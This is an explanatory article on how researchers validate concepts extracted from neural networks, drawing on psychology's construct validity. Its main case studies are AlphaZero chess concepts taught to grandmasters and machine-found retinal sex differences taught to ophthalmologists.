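# Validating machine-discovered concepts where no game result can check them

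## What has to be checked when a machine finds a concept

Interpretability research tries to work out what a trained machine-learning model has learned and to express it in a form people can follow. Most interpretability researchers want to debug a model or find out whether it is safe, but some want to learn from it. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of the field, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) infer that if an AI system outperforms the tools people have designed for some science, it probably represents something about the world that nobody yet knows. The hope is to extract that knowledge and teach it to people.

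In the best-known attempt, researchers extracted new concepts from AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself and now plays far better than any person, and four grandmasters then studied them. Schut (2025) describes the work in an Oxford thesis, *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge*, and says one reason for choosing chess was that the truth is easier to validate there than at the frontiers of science or medicine. A win is an outcome check, meaning a result that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, like a death or a measurement, and that researchers can use to score a concept. Many fields have no such result, or have one that takes twenty years and is very expensive to get. Researchers then have to use a proxy in place of the outcome check, and they can trust the concept only as much as they trust the proxy.

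Schut defines a concept as "a unit of knowledge". Knowledge here means information that helps with a task, as knowing what a beak is helps a person identify birds. Calling it a unit means that irrelevant material has been removed. A concept in this sense can be picked out, passed on and applied to new cases.

A neural network acquires its concepts through training, which adjusts its numerical weights to improve its predictions. Any regularity in the data that helps can end up in those weights, whether or not a person has ever named it. Sharkey and colleagues give several examples. One small network learned modular addition (clock arithmetic, in which 9 plus 5 makes 2) by using Fourier transforms, a method that researchers understood only in retrospect. Image models tend to recognise elephants more by the texture of the hide than by shape. They have also recognised fish by the fingers of the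 fishermen holding them, which is a regularity in the photographs rather than a feature of fish.

### Getting a concept out of a network

A network turns each input into lists of numbers, called activations, and one can treat each list as a point in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Researchers look for directions in this space because studying one number, or neuron, at a time mostly fails. Single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things.

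A concept vector is a direction in a network's activations that researchers take to represent a concept. To find one for "striped", they collect images with and without stripes, record the activations $z$ that each image produces, and train a linear classifier to separate the two groups. The direction that separates them is the concept vector $v$. The product $v \cdot z$ scores how strongly the concept is present in an image. If $v$ captures the concept, striped images not used in training will score higher than plain ones. The method assumes that the network represents the concept along a straight line, which is true of many concepts but not all. It also needs examples that have already been sorted, and when a person sorts them, the method finds a concept that the person already had.

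A sparse autoencoder avoids the sorting. It is a second network that splits a model's activations into many features, few of them active at once. It takes in the activations $x$, converts them into a longer list of features $z$, and tries to rebuild the original from that list as $\hat{x}$. In one common version, training minimises

$$\|\hat{x}-x\|_2^2+\lambda\|z\|_1,$$

where the squared term penalises a poor reconstruction and the $\lambda$ term penalises having many features switched on. The reasoning is that a large body of text covers a great many ideas while any one sentence contains only a few. To name a feature, researchers usually show a language model some texts that activate it strongly and some that do not, and ask what the active ones have in common.

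Researchers disagree about how useful these autoencoders are. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, accept that they do badly at detecting concepts specified in advance. On 113 classification tasks assembled by Kantamneni and colleagues, classifiers built on autoencoder features did no better than classifiers built directly on the model's own activations. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that the method is most useful when nobody can say beforehand what to look for, as when a researcher asks what makes people click on a headline. That seems right, but a footnote explains that "unknown" means only that the researcher could not have specified the answer. The answer may be a concept everyone already has, such as "surprise".

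The features also leave out much of the information in the model's activations. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers replaced activations inside the language model GPT-4 with reconstructions from an autoencoder of 16 million features, its performance dropped to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Training the autoencoder on different data also yields different features, which casts doubt on the idea that they are the natural units of the model's knowledge.

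Saliency works on the inputs. It is a score for how strongly each input affects a model's prediction, and in a common form it averages, over all the examples, how steeply the model's error $L$ changes as one nudges input $x_i$:

$$r_i=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right|.$$

Saliency methods can narrow a search, but Sharkey and colleagues cite work by Adebayo and colleagues showing that some of them produce scores that depend on neither the model nor the process that generated the data. Names for internal directions can also mislead. Bolukbasi and colleagues showed people the texts that most strongly activated a given direction in the language model BERT, and people read very different meanings into the direction depending on which collection the texts came from. A label on a feature is therefore a hypothesis, and Sharkey and colleagues criticize the field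 for often mistaking such hypotheses for conclusions.

### Five questions

Someone who says that a machine-found concept is valid may be answering any of these:

1. Does the model use the concept?
2. Does it track something in the world?
3. Is it new?
4. Can people learn it?
5. Is it worth having?

A concept can pass some of these checks and fail others. Peng and colleagues list some features from an autoencoder trained on speeches in the US Congress, including one labelled "A person named Katie or Kathryn". If the label is accurate, the feature is real, since anyone can find those names in the speeches. It is also new, in the sense that political scientists are unlikely to have included it in their schemes for sorting speeches. It is easy to learn, but it has almost no use. Reading the speeches cannot show whether any model's predictions depend on it.

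Schut points out that a network has room to encode many features by chance, including some that play no part in its decisions. To show that the model uses a concept, researchers have to change the activations along the concept's direction and see whether the output changes as expected. How much this matters depends on the purpose. A safety auditor needs an explanation that is faithful to the model, while someone looking for signs of a disease can accept one that is wrong about the model as long as it is right about the biology.

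Novelty is hard to establish because any description in ordinary words will resemble ideas people already have. Schut suggests that a truly new concept might need a new word. It is easier to test whether people can learn a concept, by teaching it to them and examining them afterwards, but they can learn a false idea just as well as a true one.

Evidence that a concept corresponds to something real is often reported as an AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The score does not show what the ranking is based on. Suppose a hospital scans its sickest patients on a portable machine. A model could then predict death from the look of that machine's images without having learned anything about disease. Severity of illness is a confounder here, a factor linked to both the signal and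 the outcome that makes one seem to explain the other. Peng and colleagues cite several cases in healthcare where accurate models may have relied on spurious features of this general kind.

The usual safeguard is to test the model on an independent cohort, a group of people collected separately from the group used to build it. This catches quirks of the original group but not confounders that both groups share, such as the use of portable scanners, which many hospitals own.

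### Finding an idea and justifying it

An old distinction in the philosophy of science suggests that it need not matter whether a concept came from a machine nobody understands. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* explains, much of the field in the twentieth century separated the "context of discovery", in which someone comes up with an idea, from the "context of justification", in which people defend and test it. Karl Popper held that how an idea occurs to someone may interest psychologists but has no bearing on whether the idea is justified. Later philosophers objected that discovery involves more reasoning than Popper allowed, but even they agree that a good method of arriving at hypotheses does not guarantee a correct one.

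Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, applies the distinction to neural networks. Anyone with access to a network can inspect every weight, but in general nobody can say what rules the weights amount to. Duede accepts that this opacity is a serious problem when the network's output is the finding or the basis for a medical decision. It is harmless when the output only suggests where to look and scientists then justify the claim by other means.

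One of Duede's two cases is about predicting where earthquake aftershocks strike. The best existing theory had an AUROC of 0.583, not much better than guessing. Researchers divided the earth's surface into tiles and trained a network to classify each tile as "aftershock" or "not aftershock" from the details of the main shock. The network reached 0.85, which showed that there was a pattern to find. The researchers compared its forecasts with the spatial distributions that known physical quantities would generate. Three quantities that geophysicists had not thought relevant, including the maximum change in shear stress, accounted for nearly all the variation in the forecasts. None of the three had been an input to the network.

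Fitting the forecasts shows only that the three quantities agree with a network. In Duede's account, the revised theory is justified because it relates known physical quantities in ways consistent with first principles, helps to explain aftershocks and predicts them better than the old theory. A seismologist could check all of that without knowing that the network existed. A concept found in headlines can also be checked independently. Peng and colleagues note that once somebody has named the concept, one can mark headlines for it directly and test whether the marked ones attract more clicks, with no further need for the activations.

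The argument is sound, but it assumes that the idea can then be tested in the normal way. Seismologists can check an idea against records of where aftershocks fell, and mathematicians can look for a proof. No such record lists the right answers for a model that scores faces for trustworthiness or patients for frailty. If the main reason to believe in a concept is that an accurate model contains it, then the justification rests on the model, and Duede grants that opacity does harm in that case.

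### Measuring something that has no criterion

Psychologists faced this problem long before neural networks existed. They ordinarily validate a test by picking a criterion, measuring it separately and computing the correlation. This works for an employer who gives applicants a block test only to predict something useful, but not for a test of anxiety or hostility, which have no agreed criterion. An expert's judgment may not supply one either. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, imagine a psychiatrist who rates an easygoing patient as "rigid" partly because the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. A test that counts dots in a drawing may sample rigidity just as well.

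"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) explains how to check that a measure captures what its makers say it captures when no single criterion exists, by looking at how it relates to other things. The paper invents a test X that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. The correlation needs no interpretation if X is used only to predict sweating. A claim that X measures proneness to anxiety needs more evidence, because X might equally measure academic ambition. In the example, X also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, 0.55 with how far painful electric shocks impair thinking, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aim. We would expect this whole pattern if X measured anxiety, but not if it measured ambition.

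Cronbach and Meehl call the set of laws that connects a trait to other traits and to observations a "nomological network". At least some of the laws must concern observable things, and the claim must be able to fail. "Rationalization is not construct validation," they write, and even a successful construct is adopted without ever being shown to be correct.

A poor criterion can still be a starting point. People first judged temperature by touch, and they came to trust thermometers partly because the readings roughly agreed with touch. Thermometers then proved more consistent than touch and made other regularities clearer, such as samples of the same material melting at nearly the same reading. Eventually a theory of heat explained the readings. By then, nobody would have used touch to correct a thermometer. Expert opinion might be a similar starting point for validating a machine-found concept.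 But a new construct has few known connections to anything else, and a concept newly extracted from a network has fewer than most, so there is little to test it against. People who do not share the surrounding theory also have no reason to accept the validation.

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed measuring several traits by several methods and tabulating all the correlations. Different measures of the same trait should agree (convergent validation) and should be distinguishable from measures of other traits (discriminant validation). Agreement between very similar methods shows only reliability. In one early study, schoolchildren's ratings of each other's courtesy and honesty correlated 0.74. Their ratings of courtesy correlated only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy, so the ratings reflected the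 children's rating habits far more than courtesy.

A classic failure is a test of social intelligence that the psychologist R. L. Thorndike examined in 1936. Three of its parts correlated with one another at between 0.23 and 0.31, but with parts of a similarly formatted test of general mental alertness at between 0.31 and 0.48. The data gave no evidence that the test measured anything distinct from ordinary mental ability.

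Two networks trained on the same brain scans will often agree, but by this standard their agreement is mostly evidence of reliability. Agreement with a blood test comes closer to showing validity. Other explanations for the result, such as age, also need to be measured. Even with a high AUROC, a machine-found sign of dementia fails in the same way as social intelligence if it follows patients' ages more closely than it follows any other measure of dementia.

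## Chess concepts from AlphaZero, taught to four grandmasters

Chess offers about the cleanest test a machine-found concept could get. AlphaZero started with only the rules, and its network learned to predict the results of its games against itself. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (PNAS, 2025; preprint 2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to extract concepts that the program has and people lack, and to teach them to four of the world's best players. At most steps, they could use AlphaZero's strength or its evaluation of a position to settle a question that would need a proxy in another field.

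McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, had already found that they could predict many human chess concepts from the network's activations, although it had never seen a human game. Since AlphaZero had learned familiar concepts independently, it may well have learned some unfamiliar ones too, which was a reason to look for them inside the network.

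### How the program ranks lines of play

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. For any position, the network outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result. The search then uses these numbers to explore a tree of possible continuations. Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, who worked on an open-source version called Leela Chess Zero, gives the rule for what to explore next. In position $s$ the search tries the move $a$ with the highest

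$$U(s,a)=Q(s,a)+c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

Here $Q$ is the move's estimated value so far, $P$ is the network's probability for it, $N$ counts visits and $c$ is a constant. Good moves keep a high $Q$, so the search visits them more often. The second term shrinks as a move's visits increase, so the search also returns to moves it has visited less. When the search ends, the value estimates and visit counts rank the lines of play. This ranking is a forecast of game results, made by a network trained on the results of earlier games, and the search produces it without playing a game to the end.

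### From a disagreement to a direction

Schut and colleagues wanted concepts that AlphaZero had learned late in training, because those were likely to be complex. They took two versions of the program 75 Elo points apart and kept positions from AlphaZero's games in which the two networks preferred different moves (3,974 positions, according to their preprint). Under the standard formula for Elo, the chess rating system, a 75-point lead gives an expected score of about 61%. Ratings are calculated from wins, draws and losses, so they do test which version is better overall. They don't show which version is right in a given position, and the stronger one will sometimes be wrong.

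For each position, the researchers compared the line that the search chose with lines it rated lower, by value estimate or visit count. They ignored pairs with similar ratings, since the choice between those could be arbitrary. Let $z_t^{+}$ be the activations in one layer of the network at step $t$ of the chosen line, and $z_{t,j}^{-}$ the activations at the same step of a worse line that branches off at step $j$. The concept vector $v$ is the solution to

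$$\min_v \|v\|_1 \quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^{+}\;\ge\; v\cdot z_{t,j}^{-}\quad\text{for all } t\le T,\ j\le \tilde T,$$

where $T$ is the length of the line and $\tilde T$ is the latest branching point. In words, the concept has to score at least as high at every step of the good line as at the same step of the worse ones. Minimising $\|v\|_1$, the sum of the absolute values of the vector's entries, pushes most entries to zero and so keeps the concept simple. For a concept that a good plan avoids, such as losing a piece, the inequality runs the other way.

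As written, the problem has the useless solution $v=0$, which makes both sides of every inequality zero and minimises the norm. A working version needs a positive gap between the two sides, for instance $v\cdot(z_t^{+}-z_{t,j}^{-})\ge 1$. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues adapted the method to another chess network in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, and zero also minimises the loss function they give. Both groups report results that a zero vector could not produce, so the omission is probably only in the write-ups.

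A more serious worry is that the inequalities are too easy to satisfy. One of the layers that Schut and colleagues searched has 16,384 dimensions, and a single position supplies far fewer inequalities than that. Some direction will therefore usually separate the good line from the bad ones, even if no general idea lies behind the choice. The direction has to be tested on other positions to show that it represents a general idea.

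Poupart's results suggest that this is a demanding test. He trained a sparse autoencoder on pairs of better and worse lines from Leela, then trained a linear classifier on the autoencoder's features to tell which kind of line a position came from. On unseen examples, the classifier had a precision of 0.58 and a recall of 0.57. Random guessing would give about 0.5 for both if the two kinds were equally common. Schut and colleagues could still be right, because they look for many directions that each apply to a few positions, while Poupart's classifier had to find one rule for all positions. But their method will also find many meaningless directions, which the filters have to remove.

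### Filtering with a second machine

The first filter tests whether another program can learn the concept. The researchers look for further positions, called prototypes, in which the vector satisfies its inequalities, and split them at random into a training set and a test set. The student is an earlier version of AlphaZero, the latest one that chooses the same best move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of cases. They train it to imitate the finished program's move probabilities on the training prototypes, then count how often the two choose the same move on the test prototypes.

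This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. Schut and colleagues link that figure to the 20% threshold for choosing a student, so the stage may have removed some candidates because earlier versions of AlphaZero had already learned them, not because they were impossible to teach.

As a control, the researchers also trained some students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. These students improved much less than those trained on prototypes. Fifty passes through a small set of prototypes brought a student to a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 training iterations of ordinary self-play to reach. But the students trained on prototypes also did better on random positions. Training on prototypes seems to have improved their chess in general, so some of the gain did not come from learning the particular concept.

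The filter measures how closely a student agrees with the teacher and doesn't require the student to win a game. Agreement is useful here because the teacher wins, but a student could learn to match a bad teacher just as closely.

The second filter is for novelty, and it uses no game results at all. Schut and colleagues passed 17,184 positions through the network and counted the independent directions that the activations spanned, once for AlphaZero's games and once for grandmasters' games. In layer 19 the counts were 8,269 for AlphaZero and 7,857 for the grandmasters. In layer 23, which feeds the choice of move, they were 6,771 and 6,544. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from $k$ basis vectors $u_i^{h}$ drawn from human games, and again from $k$ basis vectors $u_i^{a}$ drawn from AlphaZero's games. The novelty score is the difference between the two errors:

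$$\min_{\beta}\Big\|v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u_i^{h}\Big\|^2-\min_{\gamma}\Big\|v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u_i^{a}\Big\|^2.$$

A concept passed the second filter if it could be rebuilt better from AlphaZero's games at every $k$ tested. This filter removed 27.1% of the concepts that had survived the first. Out of 1,000 candidates, 24 would survive the first filter and 17 or 18 would survive both.

The score compares AlphaZero's games with games grandmasters have played, which show only part of what grandmasters know. A player may understand an idea and reject it, or rarely get the chance to use it. The comparison also uses a network trained on AlphaZero's own games, and that network might well draw finer distinctions among positions like those.

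Lomasov and colleagues found some indirect evidence that late layers hold unfamiliar material. In an 18-layer network that plays at grandmaster level without search, their classifiers detected familiar concepts such as center control with roughly 80 to 85% accuracy in the early layers, but only 50 to 65% by layer 15. They read this as a drift towards "alien" representations. It could also mean that late layers discard information no longer needed to pick a move.

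### The lessons and the results

The four players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each studied three or four concepts over three phases, with four puzzles per concept in each phase, and no two players had the same set. In phase 1 they solved puzzles unaided. In phase 2 they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations. In phase 3 they tried new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers assigned puzzles to phases 1 and 3 at random and never told the players what the concepts were or which puzzles shared one.

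| Grandmaster | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The counts for each player come from the PNAS version, and the totals are sums of those counts. The preprint gives only percentages. Its last figure, 44%, would be 7 of 16 and make the total 24 of 52.

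All four grandmasters improved, but the numbers are small. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and fell on 2. The changes must be whole numbers that add up to 11, so the standard error should be at least about 0.32. Even at that minimum, the gain would be unlikely to be luck. But if we count only the direction of the changes, a fair coin would give a split at least as lopsided as 8 to 2 about 11% of the time. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions need a larger one.

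Even if the improvement is real, it might not come from learning the concepts. The puzzles before and after the lesson were different, and with only four per concept in each phase, one easy set could account for a rise. The players may also have learned something more general, that the answer to these puzzles is likely to be a quiet move that looks wrong. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and argue that elite players are less open to it because they look for such moves anyway. That is plausible, but the study can't test it. Neither version of the paper reports a control group of players who learned from random AlphaZero positions, although the machine students had that control. Since the players studied different concepts, a simple alternative would have been to test each player on a concept that only another player had studied.

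One of the published puzzles shows how hard it is to say what a player learned. The grandmaster put a bishop on e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first played it to g5, provoking Black to advance a pawn from h7 to h6, and then retreated it to e3, so the two positions differed only in that pawn. In one continuation, White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight several moves later and come out better, but the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were still on h7. The player's score on puzzles for this concept rose from zero out of four to two out of four.

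In Lichess' *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a chess blogger doubts that much of the grandmasters' improvement came from learning a concept. The blogger argues that people often know the relevant idea but miss the move because they overlook something deep in the variations. Schut and colleagues agree that provoking a weakness is an old idea, and say the novelty lies in how AlphaZero combines and applies such ideas. They also concede that it is not immediately clear what this puzzle has in common with their other example of the same concept. The blogger's explanation also fits the improvement, because a player who has learned to take odd-looking moves seriously will spend more time calculating them.

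The correct answer to each puzzle was AlphaZero's move. According to the preprint, the researchers kept a puzzle only if the results of self-play from the position matched AlphaZero's estimate, so game results did serve as a check at this stage. The preprint also reports that the value estimates are noisy and that in some drawn positions the choice of one correct move is arbitrary. A right move with the wrong reasoning counted as wrong, so part of the marking depended on human judgment.

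### What AlphaZero's strength is evidence for

AlphaZero's rating reflects the overall quality of its moves. It is much weaker evidence for any one concept, because a program can win most of its games despite some useless or slightly harmful habits. To test a concept directly, one could suppress its direction in the network, play a few thousand games and see whether the program plays worse. The PNAS article describes no such matches. It also doesn't report whether the grandmasters won more games after learning the concepts, and an improvement would be hard to detect with only four players.

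A program's strength is also specific to the conditions in which it has won. The network that Lomasov and colleagues studied has a rating of about 2750 in ordinary chess but falls towards amateur level in Chess960, which shuffles the back-row pieces at the start. Its concepts were also harder to read in Chess960, where a classifier for knight outposts was 72% accurate, compared with 84% on ordinary positions.

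Chess allows individual concepts to be checked, and *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) does this for concepts that language models proposed. Each concept, or motif, is a short computer program that returns true or false for a position. The paper's method, BinProp, has a language model suggest motifs and keeps those that occur more often in 100,000 winning positions than in 100,000 losing ones. To explain why one move is better than another, it picks the motifs that best fit a few sample positions and tests them on 24 new ones. Eight of these follow the better move, eight follow the weaker one, and eight start along the good line but include a single weaker move that loses the advantage. A motif's score is its lowest accuracy across the three groups.

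That last group catches motifs that fit only by coincidence. In one example, "Black has a pawn on d6" is true after the good move and false after the weaker one, but it is also true after the good line has gone wrong, so it can't be the reason for the advantage. Most motifs score poorly. Those from the language model Claude Fable 5 averaged 0.03 when Press and Golubev just asked for them and 0.30 with BinProp, the highest average among the eight models they tried.

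Evaluations by the chess engine Stockfish 18 determined which positions counted as good, so they were still the proxy for winning. Without them, the evidence would have been much weaker. Press and Golubev asked 15 titled players to choose between pairs of explanations, and the players preferred BinProp's in 60% of 232 choices (confidence interval 49 to 71%). Two players who judged the same pair agreed only 63% of the time.

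### Which steps would work without a game

Many of the methods would carry over to a field with no winners, because finding a direction, teaching it and comparing it with human practice are all operations on a model and some data. But the field would lack information about which line, model or answer is better.

| Step | What game results contribute in chess | Without a game |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a teacher | Ratings show which version is stronger | Fails, unless some other outcome ranks the models |
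| Finding cases where two models disagree | Nothing | Works, but doesn't show which model is right |
| Fitting a vector to better and worse examples | Value estimates, trained on results, define "better" | The mathematics works; "better" needs another definition |
| Teaching a second model | The teacher's strength makes agreement with it worth having | Works as a test of whether the concept is learnable, but not of whether it is true |
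| Filtering for novelty | Nothing | Works wherever there is a good record of human practice |
| Marking people's answers | AlphaZero's move, backed by self-play, is the answer key | Fails, and needs a proxy |
| Testing a concept on near misses | An engine can evaluate any altered position | Fails, unless researchers can alter a case and observe the result |
| Showing that the concept is worth having | Players who learn it should win more, though the study did not measure this | Fails, and needs some other benefit to measure |

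## Eye doctors taught to see a patient's sex in the retina

A patient's sex is recorded independently of what a doctor or a machine sees in the retina. Researchers can therefore teach people a machine-found sign of sex and check their answers against that record, without relying on the machine.

Ophthalmologists photograph the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, to look for disease. They don't learn to tell a man's retina from a woman's, and long had no reason to think it possible. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained networks on photographs from 284,335 patients to predict risk factors for heart disease, including sex. The AUROC for sex was 0.97 both on 12,026 other patients from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and on 999 from EyePACS, an American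 screening service for diabetic eye disease. The test patients weren't in the training data, but they came from the same two sources, so neither group was a fully independent cohort.

Poplin and colleagues also made saliency maps. Ophthalmologists examined 100 of the maps for sex prediction without knowing what the maps were for. The maps highlighted the optic disc, the pale spot where the nerve leaves the eye, in 78% of cases and the blood vessels in 71%. They came from smaller, weaker networks than the ones that scored 0.97, so they may not describe the better networks. The maps also show only location, not how the disc or vessels differ between the sexes.

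### From a network to five features

Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, set out to name the differences and teach them. They worked in four phases and then gave a lesson.

In the first phase, the researchers trained a network to predict sex from retinal photographs, using images from the public ODIR collection and Vancouver General Hospital. They left out diseased eyes so that the network couldn't rely on illnesses more common in one sex. On unseen photographs, it reached an AUROC of 0.66 for ODIR and 0.73 for Vancouver, while a copy trained on shuffled labels scored 0.48 and 0.42. The network had learned something, but it predicted sex much less well than Poplin's, which had about 540 times as many training images.

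In the second phase, the researchers developed hypotheses using saliency maps and photographs they altered step by step to make the network classify them more strongly as male or female. Pushing a photograph towards "male" added thick tubes that looked like blood vessels and sharpened the edge of the optic disc. Pushing it towards "female" made the disc fade. The researchers admit that reading such pictures is subjective, so they used them only as inspiration for 14 hypotheses. Each had a measurement and a predicted direction, such as "the ring around the disc is darker in men".

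In the third phase they tested all 14 on 100 new photographs, and in the fourth they retested nine of them on another 400. The network was not used in either test. The table shows those nine, with each effect size given as the difference between the male and female averages in standard deviations.

| Predicted difference in men's eyes | Effect, 100 images | Effect, 400 images | Adjusted P | Passed? |
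|---|---|---|---|---|
| More nodes in the vessel network | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.014 | Yes |
| More branches | 1.07 | 0.27 | 0.016 | Yes |
| Darker ring around the disc | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.023 | Yes |
| Greater total vessel length | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.045 | Yes |
| More vessel area, upper quadrant on the temple side | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.048 | Yes |
| Larger optic disc | 0.71 | 0.12 | 0.18 | No |
| More vessel area, lower quadrant on the temple side | 0.51 | 0.05 | 0.40 | No |
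| More vessel area overall | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.42 | No |
| Smaller vessel-free zone at the centre | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.42 | No |

Testing 14 hypotheses invites false positives, since each has a chance of passing by luck. Delavari and colleagues made no correction in the third phase, which was only meant to produce a shortlist. In the fourth they used the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false discoveries among the results one accepts. It sorts the $m$ P-values from smallest to largest and replaces the $i$-th with

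$$\tilde p_{(i)}=\min_{j\ge i}\frac{m}{j}\,p_{(j)}.$$

Every effect shrank in the retest, as one would expect after choosing the largest differences in a small sample. The difference in disc size, which had been one of the more convincing results, nearly disappeared.

But the evidence for two of the five features that held up is weak. The P-values are consistent with one-sided tests, which are defensible because the hypotheses specified a direction, but two-sided tests would have put total vessel length and the quadrant measure above 0.05. The third phase's results also include ten P-values below 0.05, not nine. The tenth, for vessel area around the centre of the retina, does not appear among the retests, and counting it as a failure would leave the same two features just short of significance. The 500 test photographs also came from only 367 patients, some of whom contributed both eyes,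 which are not independent evidence.

The other three features are better supported, but nodes and branches measure nearly the same thing, so it seems fairer to say the study found two differences than five. Men's photographs show a somewhat denser tree of vessels and a somewhat darker ring around the disc.

### The lesson

Delavari and colleagues then recruited 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs. In each trial, participants saw a man's retina beside a woman's and tried to pick the man's. They did 100 trials without feedback, took a lesson lasting about 15 minutes, and did another 100. The lesson was a short illustrated presentation on the features, followed by 50 practice trials with feedback.

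| Group | Before | During practice | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 74.3% | 65.9% |
| Non-experts | 52.0% | 80.2% | 66.2% |

Neither group did significantly better than chance before the lesson, and both improved by about 14 percentage points. For the ophthalmologists, the reported effect size is $d = 2.63$, which is very large by the usual standards of psychology. It is the average gain divided by the typical spread of scores between participants, which was only about five points. The figure means that nearly everyone improved by a similar amount. It doesn't measure how accurate they became, and they still got a third of the pairs wrong.

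Years of looking at retinas gave the ophthalmologists no advantage. Delavari and colleagues compare this with Biederman and Shiffrar's study of chick sexing, in which novices who had learned one simple distinguishing feature did about as well as professionals. Finding the feature may be harder than learning to use it.

This study is the closest match to the chess study outside games. In both, researchers started with a program that could do something experts couldn't, looked inside it to find out how, taught experts what they found and tested them on new cases. But the correct answer here was the patient's recorded sex rather than the program's own choice, as it was in the chess study with AlphaZero's moves, so a participant who had learned a mistaken idea from the network would have gained nothing by agreeing with it.

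Records of sex are not perfect. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) reports one test photograph where the patient's reported sex differed from their genetic sex. The model's prediction matched the genetic sex, so it counted as an error. One case proves little, but it shows the advantage of a label that researchers can check by other means.

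Like the chess study, the retina study had no control group. Some participants should have done the 50 practice trials without the presentation, because feedback alone might have taught them something. An earlier online quiz suggests that feedback doesn't explain all of the improvement. In *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) taught 210 people, some of them ophthalmologists, to use other features, chiefly the angle between certain veins. They also gave 50 practice images with feedback, but the average score afterwards was 54%. Judging one image at a time is harder than choosing between two, but that accounts for only part of the gap, so the content of the Vancouver lesson probably mattered too.

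Oddly, both Vancouver groups did better in practice than in the final test. Delavari and colleagues suggest that the learning may not have lasted. Another possibility is that the practice pairs were easier.

### How much of the signal people learned

Picking the man's retina out of a pair is almost exactly the task that an AUROC measures, so the participants' results can go on the same scale as the networks'. The photographs, however, differed between studies.

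The comparison also includes a method that needs no neural network. In *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2026) describe a formula based on 42 measurements that ophthalmologists already understood, such as vessel angles, the shape of the disc and the colours around it. They report an accuracy of 80.4% in people over 40, which appears to be an AUROC of about 0.80.

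| Who or what is judging | Correct choices per 100 pairs |
|---|---|
| Poplin and colleagues' network | 97 |
| Korot and colleagues' network | 93 |
| Yamashita and colleagues' 42 measurements | about 80 |
| Delavari and colleagues' network | 66 to 73 |
| People after the lesson | 66 |
| People before the lesson | 52 |

Delavari and colleagues note that people ended up performing as well as the network that had inspired the lesson, and say this is consistent with people having learned everything extracted from it. But a person and a network can get the same score while being right about different eyes. To show that people had learned what the network had learned, one would have to check whether they also made the same mistakes.

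The small size of the measured differences is another reason for doubt. If the measurements are roughly bell-shaped, choosing by a feature with an effect size of 0.30 would identify the man in about 58 pairs out of 100. Using vessel density and the darker ring together would raise that to about 61. Using all five features would raise it to 65 if they were completely independent, but four of them describe the same vessels. The participants scored 66. Perhaps the test photographs showed clearer differences, or perhaps people learned something during practice that was not in the presentation.

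In either case, the lesson covered only a small part of what the best networks use. In Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute's *novel ai model explains retinal sex difference* (2024), Ipek Oruç, who led the study, likewise takes the modest final score as a sign of further differences that nobody has discovered.

Delavari and colleagues also did not show that their network uses the five features. They measured the features in photographs but never changed one to see whether the network's output changed. Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) ran that kind of test in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*. They trained an image generator alongside a classifier, altered one visual attribute at a time and recorded the effect on the classification. They report previously unknown differences between men's and women's retinas, but offer them as hypotheses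 for others to test.

The findings from different methods agree somewhat, which is encouraging. Yamashita and colleagues, working in Japan from clinical knowledge, found a greener area around the disc in women. Researchers in Vancouver, working from hypotheses inspired by a network, found a brighter ring in women. These could well be the same difference. Dieck and colleagues found no difference in colour, but their image processing removes most of it.

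### Camera, age and eye size

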